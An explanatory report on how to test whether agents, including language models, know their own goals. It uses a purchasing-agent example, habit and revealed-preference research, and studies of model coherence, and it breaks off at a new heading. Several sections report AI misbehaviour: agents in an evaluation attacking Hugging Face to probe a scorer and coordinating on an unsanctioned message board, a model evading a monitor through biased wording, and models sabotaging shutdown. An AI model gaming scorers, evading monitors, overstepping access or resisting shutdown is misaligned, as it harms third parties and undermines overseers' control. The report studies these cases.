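# Do agents know their own goals? How to test self-descriptions, and whether reflection can correct them

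## What it means to state a goal, and to be wrong about it

An agent's stated goal is what it says it is trying to achieve. Its operative goal is whatever in the agent selects its actions, whether or not the agent can describe it. Agents here include people, animals and computer programs, though only some of them can state a goal. The stated and operative goals often coincide. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied cases where they differ, and computer scientists have joined them since language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) began to give fluent accounts of their own aims.

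Suppose a manufacturing company has a purchasing agent, which could be an employee or software built on a language model. When a manager asks how it decides, the agent answers, "I choose the cheapest supplier that meets the specification." But when a contract comes up for renewal, it tends to keep its current supplier, sometimes even when a rival has offered the same part for less.

The mismatch alone does not show that the statement is false. The purchaser may count the cost of switching as part of the price, or it may never have seen the rival's quote. But it may instead renew whatever contract is in front of it, and talk about cheapness because purchasers usually do.

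### Three things called a goal

People can argue for a long time about whether the purchaser "really" wants the cheapest supplier before noticing that they mean different things by a goal. One person may mean a representation inside the agent that selects the supplier, such as a stored comparison of prices, so that changing it would change the orders. Another may mean the pattern that best predicts the orders, whatever happens inside the agent. A third may mean what the agent says it wants.

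The classic statement of the predictive sense comes from the philosophy of mind. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how an opponent might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. The opponent could work from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature (the physical stance), or from the program, assuming that it runs as its designers intended (the design stance). Neither was practical against the best programs of the day, so the opponent used what Dennett called the intentional stance. This meant assuming that the machine had certain information and goals, such as checkmate or winning pieces, and then working out the most reasonable move. His definition requires only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the machine predicts and explains what it does, not that the machine really has them. But he did not think such ascriptions were arbitrary. *Grokking the Intentional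 Stance*, an online essay on his view, quotes him as calling belief "a perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that only someone who adopts the predictive strategy can discern.

The method attributes beliefs and desires together, so the same behavior can fit more than one goal. Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the system knows or how it weighs its goals, and only later doubt its rationality. If the purchaser chooses an expensive renewal, an observer can therefore keep "wants the cheapest" by supposing that the purchaser missed a quote, or replace it with "wants continuity".

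An operative goal is part of an agent's inner mechanism, and the pattern that predicts the agent's behavior is evidence about that goal. But the mechanism need not represent any outcome. It may simply cause the agent to sign when a renewal notice arrives.

### Planners and habits

A planner predicts the consequences of possible actions and takes the one whose consequences it rates best. A habit is a response that a situation triggers because the response was rewarded or repeated there before, regardless of what the outcome is worth now. At each renewal, a purchaser that plans works out what every offer would cost, while one with a habit renews when the notice arrives. As long as the current supplier is the cheapest, both place the same orders.

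Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits by changing the value of the outcome. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard demonstration. Experimenters trained rats to press a lever for food, then separately paired the food with a toxin. The rats stopped pressing, even though the lever delivered no food during the test and so they could learn nothing new from pressing it. Rats that had been trained for longer kept pressing.

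Habits are useful mainly because every real agent has limited time, memory and computation. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) notes that habits reduce the cognitive demands of goal-directed action. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a learner driver, who plans each manoeuvre at first and later changes gear without thinking about it. According to the psychology review *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, habits can form while people pursue goals, but once formed they respond to the context, and a change of intention has limited effect on them. The purchaser may well have picked its supplier because it was the cheapest and kept renewing long after that was no longer true. If so, its statement fairly describes how the behaviour began.

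An agent's behaviour can be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) call the choice between wholly goal-directed and wholly habitual behaviour a false dichotomy. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) tests one way the two could combine, a hierarchy in which a goal-directed process selects among single actions and ready-made habitual sequences. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a tea drinker who decides to make tea and then carries out the steps with teabag, hot water and pouring as one unit. A purchaser could likewise plan which parts to buy but renew the contracts out of habit.

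Daily life seems to be mostly a mixture of habit and intention. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing. Habit had triggered 65 per cent of the behaviours and made 88 per cent easier to carry out, while 76 per cent agreed with the person's intentions. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least 41 per cent of the behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with intention. However, the figures are based on self-reports, so they are open to the same doubts this report examines.

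Researchers also disagree about how insensitive habits are to the value of their outcomes. Eder and colleagues had 41 people play a stockbroker game in which company emblems and buttons were each paired with a fictitious currency. Seeing an emblem made players press the button for the same currency. Once the experimenters announced that one currency was now worthless, its emblem lost this effect, so a response that looked automatic depended on the currency's value. However, activity fell in a brain region that the researchers had expected to work harder to suppress the response. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues add that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. If a rival's discount is trivial, we learn very little about a purchaser from its not switching.

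*P₂B*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, uses "planning" more broadly. It defines planning in terms of predicted consequences but also counts a set of heuristics that approximates the procedure. On that definition, a purchaser that always renews is a planner as long as renewing usually turns out cheap. This makes "I am a planner" easy to satisfy, but the claim leaves out whether the purchaser would notice when renewing stopped being cheap, which is what a manager would most want to know. The essay grants that replacing calculation with heuristics risks making a system brittle in unfamiliar environments.

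Language models also mix modes. They write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sometimes planning a later token in advance and sometimes not. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a couplet after a line ending in "grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and when researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. Nainani and colleagues gave the same task to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It also ended its line with "habit", but they found no representation of that word influencing the words before it. On programming problems, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even from one token to the next. Improvising is not quite habit in the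 psychologist's sense, but anyone who saw only the two couplets would have ascribed the same plan to both models, while the evidence suggests that Gemma was improvising.

### Ways of being right and wrong about oneself

If the purchaser's statement is true, it may have come from introspection, meaning that the report draws on the internal state it describes, by a route an outside observer lacks. *Don't Ask* (2026), a study of numerical self-reports in language models, cites Comsa and Shanahan's definition, which requires a causal connection between the state and the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the connection must be internal, so a model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output does not qualify. Accuracy is not enough either, because a model may correctly call itself a transformer (the usual type of neural network for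 language) after learning the phrase in training, without having inspected anything.

The purchaser might instead go through its order history as an auditor would. This is self-inference, and it is a perfectly good way to get the right answer, but it gives the agent no special authority. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) showed language models records of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict the rest. A separate model with the same records predicted somewhat better, so the useful information was in the records.

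A statement can also become true because somebody made it. After telling the manager that it chooses the cheapest supplier, the purchaser may start comparing quotes to be consistent with what it said. Its description is correct from then on, but isn't reliable evidence of how it chose suppliers last year. Training can have the opposite effect and make a self-description out of date. Blandfort and Pawar found that teaching a model to predict its own behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the model partly described how it used to behave.

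False statements differ in what the agent has access to. In ignorance, the purchaser lacks a relevant fact; for example, its software might hide quotes from new suppliers. In confabulation, it sincerely gives a false account without access to the real cause, such as reporting a careful comparison that never took place. In motivated distortion, the account is skewed towards what the agent would like to be true or what earns it approval. In lying, the agent deliberately says something it knows is false, and only this requires it to know some of the truth about itself.

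Some cases do not fit under a single heading. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and a study of everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but participants' own explanations favoured inner states. The mismatch could come from ignorance or from a story made up to fill a gap, but the paper's proposed explanation is that people may prefer accounts in which they act as agents, and such a preference is close to a motive.

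An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the choice, whether the agent gives it before or after acting. A purchaser that explains an order a week later may remember the comparison correctly, or reconstruct it from the log. In rationalisation, an agent constructs after the act the beliefs and goals that would have made it reasonable. This method is suspect, but it can produce a true explanation because agents often do act for reasonable reasons. A reason announced in advance can also play no part in the choice. For example, a purchaser may promise to take the cheapest offer, then renew with the incumbent out of habit, and the incumbent happens to be the cheapest.

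### Two views of the purchaser

On one view, the purchaser is a planner with a fault, and a planner can find and fix its faults. It can foresee that money lost on renewals cannot be spent elsewhere, which gives it a reason to ask where the money goes. It can then treat its own fondness for the current supplier as another fact to predict and plan around. As *P₂B* puts it, "planning is self-correcting". This view requires the purchaser to have a wider aim, here a cheap supply of usable parts, against which "keep the current supplier" counts as a biased goal. It also requires that this wider aim guides the purchaser when it examines itself. The purchaser may still have habits and be wrong about itself today.

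The rival view is that no such aim stays fixed long enough to do the correcting, because means and ends adapt to each other. The purchaser keeps one supplier for some years, engineers design around that supplier's parts, the purchaser comes to value the short delivery times it has grown used to, and eventually those times are written into the specification. The incumbent is now the cheapest supplier that meets the specification, because the specification was fitted to what the incumbent already provides. On this view, "I am a planner" is a story about the result, perhaps a socially learned one. The purchaser may calculate well, but the calculation did not begin from an end that already existed.

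A reader of *P₂B* objected that the essay speaks of "your goal" as if that were well defined. The reply was that having a goal, or something playing that role, is part of the definition of a planner. That is a reasonable definition, but it cannot show that an agent which calls itself a planner is one.

### Where a language model's self-description comes from

If the purchaser is a language model, its sentence could also have come from its training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) describes how developers train such a model. In pretraining, they adjust a neural network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may follow a question with another question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on a much smaller set of example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. They often then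 use reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the model is trained to give answers that the second network scores highly. Nobody at any of these stages checks what the model says about itself against its internal states.

So the sentence may come from human text, in which many purchasers say they choose the cheapest supplier. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training text is full of first-person reports, which a model can reproduce without any link to itself. It also notes that the same model can play a character who claims consciousness or one who denies it. When Šekrst asked a small assistant model to write a diary entry as itself, the model described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts.

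A model may also have learned the sentence from training on how to describe itself. Šekrst counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in the training texts of two families of small open models. The phrase did not appear in the older pretraining collection and appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in the newer one, but it appeared about 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues. These models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial systems, and Šekrst does not claim to settle anything about those. Still, a developer could plausibly use the same kind of training to teach a model to call itself a cost-minimiser without changing how it buys.

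Or the sentence may draw on the model's own states. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways and found that the models could sometimes describe the new behaviour, though unreliably. These results are at least compatible with introspection. Šekrst argues that a self-report counts as evidence of an inner state only if it is about the system that produces it and depends on the state it reports.

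These conditions suggest an order for the tests. Somebody judging the purchaser should first look at its orders, because its stated goal has to be compared with what it does. The next step is to check whether the self-description is about this purchaser in particular, by seeing whether it survives a rewording of the question and whether it would fit any other purchaser equally well. After that, one can test whether price produced the choice by changing the prices and, with a language model, by examining the internal states behind the report. Even if price did affect the choice, a motive may have biased the reasoning, for instance by producing a conveniently high estimate of what switching would cost. The goal itself may also have shifted to fit the supplier, even if the reasoning is unbiased. Whether the purchaser could correct its goal by reflection, that is, by examining its own goals and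 reasoning with a view to changing them, is best tested last, since a purchaser that is mistaken about what drives it may correct the wrong thing.

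## Working out from behaviour which goals an agent has

To judge whether the purchaser is right about its own goal, a manager needs evidence beyond what the purchaser says. Most of its past orders don't help, because it would have placed the same orders under several different goals.

Suppose the manager collects 400 renewals in which both the current supplier and a newcomer met the specification. Their quotes always differed by 10 dollars, half the time in favour of the current supplier and half the time in favour of the newcomer. The purchaser chose as follows:

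| | Chose current supplier | Chose newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Current supplier cheaper (200 cases) | 190 | 10 |
| Newcomer cheaper (200 cases) | 80 | 120 |

The purchaser took the cheaper offer 310 times, so "I choose the cheapest supplier" fits 77.5 per cent of its choices. However, a purchaser that only wanted to keep its existing supplier would also have renewed in the 200 cases where that supplier was cheaper. The two goals predict different choices only where the newcomer was cheaper, and in those cases the stated rule fits 60 per cent of the purchaser's choices.

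The overall figure depends heavily on which cases come up. If newcomers had undercut the current supplier in only one renewal out of ten, the same purchaser with the same tendencies would have followed its stated rule about 91.5 per cent of the time, which a manager could read as near-perfect honesty.

"Always renew" is a worse description than the stated rule, since it fits 67.5 per cent of all the choices and 40 per cent of those that test it. Price clearly has some influence, because the purchaser renewed 95 per cent of the time when renewing was cheaper and 40 per cent when it was more expensive. So the purchaser's statement is partly right but incomplete.

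The missing goal may not be loyalty. If newcomers usually deliver more slowly, the 80 expensive renewals could reflect a concern for delivery times. To tell the two goals apart, the manager would need cases in which the newcomer would deliver at least as fast. Naming the rival goals before looking at the results also helps. Wood and colleagues make this point against psychologists who hold that all behaviour serves some goal, because a defender of that view could propose another goal however many an experimenter ruled out.

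In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models avoid tedious work. They offered 20 models a shorter or a longer version of the same task, and each model had to do the one it chose. A model that picks the shorter list of names to alphabetise may dislike tedium, or it may just prefer short answers. To separate these goals, the researchers offered the same kind of choice with creative tasks, such as writing metaphors, and compared the two kinds of task at equal lengths of output. The models generally picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, which a general preference for short answers would not explain, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

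### What the current supplier is worth

The purchaser seems to weigh price against something that favours the current supplier. Economists often use a logistic model for choices like this, which puts both considerations on one scale. The model assumes that each consideration adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of renewing, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of renewals to switches.

When the current supplier was cheaper, the odds were 190 to 10, and the logarithm of 19 is 2.94. When the newcomer was cheaper, the odds were 80 to 120, which gives −0.41. Let b be the contribution of incumbency and c the contribution of a 10-dollar price advantage. Then:

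b + c = 2.94

b − c = −0.41

This gives b ≈ 1.27 and c ≈ 1.67. Incumbency therefore affects the purchaser's choice as much as a discount of 10 × 1.27 / 1.67, or about 7.60 dollars, would. A newcomer has to quote that much less than the current supplier to have an even chance. If the renewals were independent of one another, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 6 to 9 dollars.

Only the ratio of the two numbers is meaningful. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* that multiplying all the costs in such a model and the size of its random errors by the same amount leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a purchaser that cares twice as much about everything and is twice as erratic would produce the same table.

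The 7.60 dollar estimate also depends on incumbency being worth the same amount whatever the prices are. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) describes an audit that can reject this kind of assumption for dollar values inferred from language models' choices. Passing would show only that the values are coherent, and a coherent model can still misrepresent the person whose preferences it is supposed to reflect.

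The fit is no evidence for the logistic model, because two adjustable numbers can always match two frequencies. A purchaser that does not value its supplier at 7.60 dollars, or at any other price, can match them too. On 35 per cent of occasions it renews without looking at the quotes. On the rest it compares them and picks the cheaper one, but makes a mistake about one time in thirteen.

A manager can find out whether the purchaser is loyal or inattentive by looking at what it does when a rival is much cheaper. If the newcomer were 20 dollars cheaper, the logistic purchaser would switch about 89 per cent of the time. The one that sometimes renews without looking would still switch only about 60 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent if the larger gap eliminated its mistakes.

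### Testing for habit

The 20-dollar test uses the same idea as psychologists' outcome-devaluation tests, such as the experiments in which rats either stopped or kept pressing a lever after their food lost its value. Only the first responses after the change count, because bad results would eventually weaken even a pure habit.

To test the purchaser, the manager could announce that the factory will soon stop using the current supplier's parts, then send the usual renewal notice. A purchaser that decides based on the parts' value should decline the first time. One that renews from habit will sign, and will keep signing until it learns from unwanted deliveries to stop. The manager should also check that the purchaser understood the announcement, since a purchaser that didn't would also sign.

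Wood and colleagues conclude from this and other evidence that a familiar situation can set off a habit directly, without activating any goal. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained hungry people to choose carrots in a food-choice task. The participants kept choosing carrots when they could have had M&Ms, whatever their implicit attitudes to either food. Wood and colleagues also cite evidence that damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, can impair habit learning while leaving people able to learn the same tasks in a flexible, goal-directed way, and that damage to the hippocampus or medial temporal lobes can do the reverse.

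Their opponents explain cases like the carrots by proposing that another goal drove the action. Wood and colleagues cite an example from these opponents, in which a professor walks to his usual entrance although he knows that it is closed for renovation. On the goal-based view, a leftover goal of using the old door overrode his goal of using the new one. Devaluation experiments cannot rule this out, because they show only that the action does not depend on the particular outcome that the experimenter changed. The evidence from brain damage is harder to explain this way, because an extra goal would not by itself predict that each kind of learning can fail separately.

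Wood and colleagues also distinguish a habit that depends on a goal from one that only happens to serve it. For example, fastening a seat belt out of habit serves safety, but the action may not be triggered by any thought of safety. People can also override a habit if they have the motivation and the opportunity, so a purchaser that knows the manager is watching may behave like a planner during the test.

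### Goals and planning errors

Suppose the tests favour the logistic account, so that the purchaser responds to price and incumbency as if incumbency were worth 7.60 dollars. It might value continuity at that amount, or it might value only low prices and systematically underestimate newcomers. A manager would call the first a preference and the second a mistake, and would respond to them differently.

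In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot settle which goals an agent has. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planning algorithm p, which turns R into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). The planning algorithm contains all of the agent's reasoning and biases, and need not involve planning in the ordinary sense. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R).

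Their first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planning algorithm turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, since an algorithm can ignore its input and always output that policy. More observation does not help identify the reward function, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

So the purchaser's choices are compatible with all of these descriptions:

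- It values low prices and continuity, and makes random errors.
- It values only low prices, and a bias pulls it towards the current supplier.
- It values nothing at all and simply carries out its pattern of choices.
- It wants to pay as much as possible and is consistently terrible at it.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation does not justify rejecting the last two, which most people would find needlessly strange. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that specifies both a reward function and a planning algorithm also gives us the policy, since we can run the algorithm on the reward. So no description can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But once we have the policy, it takes very little extra code to add that the reward is always zero,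 or to define a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, and have the agent take the highest reward available. These empty descriptions are therefore about as short as any description can be.

A program that describes the purchaser as wanting to overpay is only slightly longer than one that describes it as wanting low prices. We can take the low-price program, reverse the sign of the reward, and have the planning algorithm reverse it back, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so we cannot use simplicity to decide whether the purchaser wants low prices or high ones.

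The formal results assume a programming language in which operations like these are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the description we would find reasonable is considerably longer than the empty ones. They argue that a reasonable description has to specify exactly how biased an agent is and where. For example, in one experiment irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would have to include that difference.

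People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and we cannot get them from observation. The logistic fit assumes that the purchaser's errors are random and do not favour either supplier. Without that assumption, the 7.60 dollars may measure a mistake. The assumption may well be sensible, but the manager should know that it does not come from the 400 renewals.

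The theorem covers only behaviour, including behaviour in situations that never arise. The purchaser's software is a different kind of evidence. If somebody inspects it and finds that it fails to load newcomers' quotes on busy days, most people would take that as good evidence of a mistake.

### Trading beliefs against values

Even when a purchaser has no biases, its choices leave some ambiguity about its goals, because they also depend on its beliefs. Suppose that switching to a new supplier saves 10 dollars if the supplier is reliable and costs 50 if it is not. One purchaser thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the supplier is unreliable. It expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 dollars, so it switches. Another purchaser puts the chance at 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent, but treats an unreliable supplier as equivalent to losing only 25 dollars. It expects to gain about 3.64 dollars,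 so it switches too. Both would stop switching if the discount fell below about 5.56 dollars, so they would place the same orders whatever the discount, even though the first purchaser minds failure more and the second thinks it more likely.

The same construction works for any agent that maximises expected utility. Let w stand for the possible states of the world that the agent cannot affect, and let P(w) be the probability it assigns to each. Let r(a, w) be the outcome of taking action a in world w, and U the utility it assigns to outcomes. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

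Σ P(w) · U(r(a, w)),

where the sum runs over all the worlds. Now pick any positive number k(w) for each world. Multiply the probability of each world by its k(w), and divide the utility of everything that happens there by the same k(w):

P′(w) = k(w) · P(w) / Z

U′(w, o) = U(o) / k(w)

Here o is an outcome, and Z is the sum of k(w) · P(w) over all worlds, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we work out the new expected utility of an action, the factors k(w) cancel:

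Σ P′(w) · U′(w, r(a, w)) = (1/Z) · Σ P(w) · U(r(a, w))

Since Z is the same for every action, the ranking of actions does not change. An agent with the new beliefs and values will make the same choices as the original.

The new utility has to depend on the world as well as on the outcome. Suppose the current supplier sometimes offers a rebate, so that the purchaser can save 10 dollars whether or not the newcomer is reliable. The second purchaser has to value that saving at 10 in the world where the newcomer is reliable and at 5 in the world where it is not. A utility function that depended only on the outcome would give the saving the same value in both worlds, and the cancellation would fail. Utility can depend on the outcome alone only if the description of each outcome already determines which k(w) applies.

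One way to pin down the purchaser's beliefs is to assume that 10 dollars are worth the same to it however the newcomer performs, and then work out its probabilities from a wide enough range of bets. That assumption is reasonable for money but less obvious for goals like continuity. (Some theorists also doubt that an agent's beliefs and values can be cleanly separated, even when the agent reflects on them.) We could instead ask the purchaser what it believes, but then we would again be relying on its self-report.

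### Stated and revealed preferences in language models

Yamin and colleagues tested language models on simplified medical diagnoses, measuring their beliefs as well as their decisions. They gave four model configurations, including two settings of GPT-5, a patient's details and asked how likely a particular condition was. Separately, they asked each model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. From the two sets of answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to avoiding a missed illness compared with avoiding a false alarm. Asking for the probabilities in other ways did not significantly change the results.

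The models' decisions were fairly, but far from perfectly, consistent with the estimated costs. But when the researchers asked the models to state the costs they would use, every model struggled to describe the ones that explained its decisions.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the two in language models, using 23 general questions and a set of concrete scenarios for each. GPT-4.1 said that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it also chose to swerve a car into one pedestrian to save five. When swerving would kill two, it chose not to. Averaged over all the questions, the probability of following a given principle shifted by about 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison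 excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions.

These shifts are large, but they do not all show a model contradicting its own goal. Accepting one death to save five does not strictly commit anyone to accepting two. Another general question was whether people value looks over money when choosing a partner, and in the matching scenario the model had to choose as "Peter" or "Kate". A model could give one answer about people in general and a different one as Kate without contradicting itself. Wang and colleagues add that the scenarios were hypothetical, so the models faced no consequences and the experiment did not test revealed preferences.

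Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The more capable models gave more coherent answers and had stronger preferences. But these were stated preferences, and a model can give coherent answers without acting on them.

In their own experiments, Wang and colleagues required the model to begin the task it had picked. They found the same increase in coherence with capability, and all 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The effect was 310 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means that a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86 per cent of the time. The exact size is uncertain because the models labelled the questions and agreed with each other only moderately. Requiring the model to begin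 the task gives its choice a consequence, but does not show that the model cares about it. Wang and colleagues therefore claim only to have measured dispositions to choose.

The gap between the values a model states and those it acts on also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in dilemmas. The researchers ranked the values by each method and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When models had to pick a side every time, agreement varied widely. When they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, agreement generally rose, and in one large Llama model it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they could also give those answers in the dilemmas, agreement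 fell to around zero or below for many models.

Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers before ranking the values, which explains much of the pattern. This reduced noise in the abstract comparisons by removing those on which a model had no firm view, but in the dilemmas it often left too few choices to rank anything. A low score in the last condition may therefore mean that a model has no settled order among its stated values, rather than that it acts against them. Similarly, the purchaser may never have decided what a familiar supplier is worth, and may answer only because the manager insists.

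### Why language models are harder than animals

If we know any two of what an agent believes, what it wants and what it does, we can often work out the third. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use this in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* to explain why goals are easier to attribute to animals than to language models. We know roughly what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses in most situations. We can therefore use its actions to work out what it believes. With a language model, we are unsure about both its goals and its beliefs.

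A model's apparent beliefs also depend far more on context than an animal's do, which undermines the method of varying one thing at a time. If we tell a model that the newcomer has gone bankrupt and its choice changes, it may have changed its belief, or it may be playing along with what it takes to be a story. There is also little difference between what a chatbot says and what it does, since all of its actions are text. We can check a person's words against their conduct, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, it is unclear which statement should count as evidence against the other. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that act through software tools may be better subjects for this reason.

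Sometimes an agent's goals remain hard to identify even when its behaviour is clear. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. The model may have been planning to conceal its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities, with no representation of the monitor. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell the two apart.

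### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) investigates why. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and how they had reasoned.

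METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The order of events fits this better than it fits an attempt to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats. An agent that can already cheat has little use for an answer key, but it needs to know what the scorer will accept.

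This explanation attributes the attack to a fairly immediate aim. The agents may have wanted to understand the scorer to get a high score, or training may have given them a habit of probing whatever assigns the score. Both would produce much the same behaviour in that evaluation. The agents' written reasoning may help distinguish the two, but it is also a kind of self-description and may leave out what drove them.

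About 700 agents joined the attack, but this is much weaker evidence about their goals than it would be if they had acted in isolation. Roughly 1,200 agents used a shared message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Since they could read each other's messages, a motive might have spread from a few agents to the rest, or some might have gone along with a plan without sharing its purpose.

Observing agents under other conditions could help separate the possible motives. If OpenAI published the scorer's rules in advance but kept the answers secret, agents that wanted to understand the scorer would no longer have a reason to attack anyone, but agents looking for answers still would. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.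 Investigators cannot answer the first question from the records of a single incident, because those records cover only the circumstances that occurred.

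## Checking whether a self-description is stable and specific to the agent

The order book is consistent with several goals, so the manager will still want to hear the purchaser's own account. Before trusting it, the manager can check whether the purchaser's answer is stable and whether it is specific to this purchaser. Most purchasers would say that they choose the cheapest supplier, and most would be roughly right. This purchaser could therefore give the same answer and be roughly right without knowing anything about itself in particular.

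### Asking the same question again

Asking a language model the same question in twenty separate conversations shows how much its position varies, because the model can start each conversation with no memory of the others and normally picks its words partly at random. Repeating a question reveals little about a person, who remembers the last answer and tries to be consistent with it.

An agent's answers may vary because it is incoherent, but *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives two other possible explanations. The first is that the question is ambiguous. In one earlier experiment, researchers told models to solve some problems and also to allow a shutdown. The models often sabotaged the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation, but the resistance largely disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. The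 second is that the agent is indifferent. A model forced to choose which of two nations' citizens to save has to name one even if it has no preference. When researchers added a neutral option to such comparisons, GPT-4o took it every time.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions meant to rule out both explanations. Some had high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Others were about the model itself, such as whether it had goals that its developers did not intend. The researchers asked each model every question 20 times. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the answers into positions, assigning two answers to different positions if no single agent could sincerely hold both. Declining to answer all 20 times counted as holding one position.

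They measured incoherence by the entropy of the split,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in position k. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0 and the effective number is 1. An even split between two positions gives 0.69 and 2, and a single dissenting answer gives 0.20 and 1.22.

Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. The results were very different for versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had fine-tuned on narrow, peculiar datasets to study how bad behaviour spreads. When asked to describe itself, the original GPT-4.1 took the same position 20 times out of 20. A version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities and averaged about 2.4 positions per question across all the questions.

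Its answers about unintended goals were just as mixed. In one conversation it claimed to strive for maximum power and influence. In another it wanted to make the world a better place, even if that meant breaking rules. Graham and colleagues call the second answer a rationalisation, but the two answers came from separate conversations, so neither was an excuse for the other. They also suspect, while acknowledging that this is a guess, that the original model's harmless tendencies were mixing with the new ones. The contradiction makes it hard to compare this model's stated goal with its operative goal, because it has no single stated goal and a researcher who asked only once could have reported either answer.

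Some of the incoherence may come from fine-tuning damaging the models' abilities. The insecure-code model's score on a school mathematics test fell by 16 percentage points, and another very incoherent model's fell by 20. However, most of the other fine-tuned models lost no ability and still contradicted themselves more than ordinary models did. Mixing innocuous data into the training removed the problem in a small number of trials with politically slanted economics answers.

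Passing this test is weak evidence of coherence. The researchers chose questions where a contradiction would be obvious, and the questions they consider clear-cut resemble those that developers train ordinary assistants to answer correctly. A purchasing agent that recites a company slogan would also pass.

### Asking in different words

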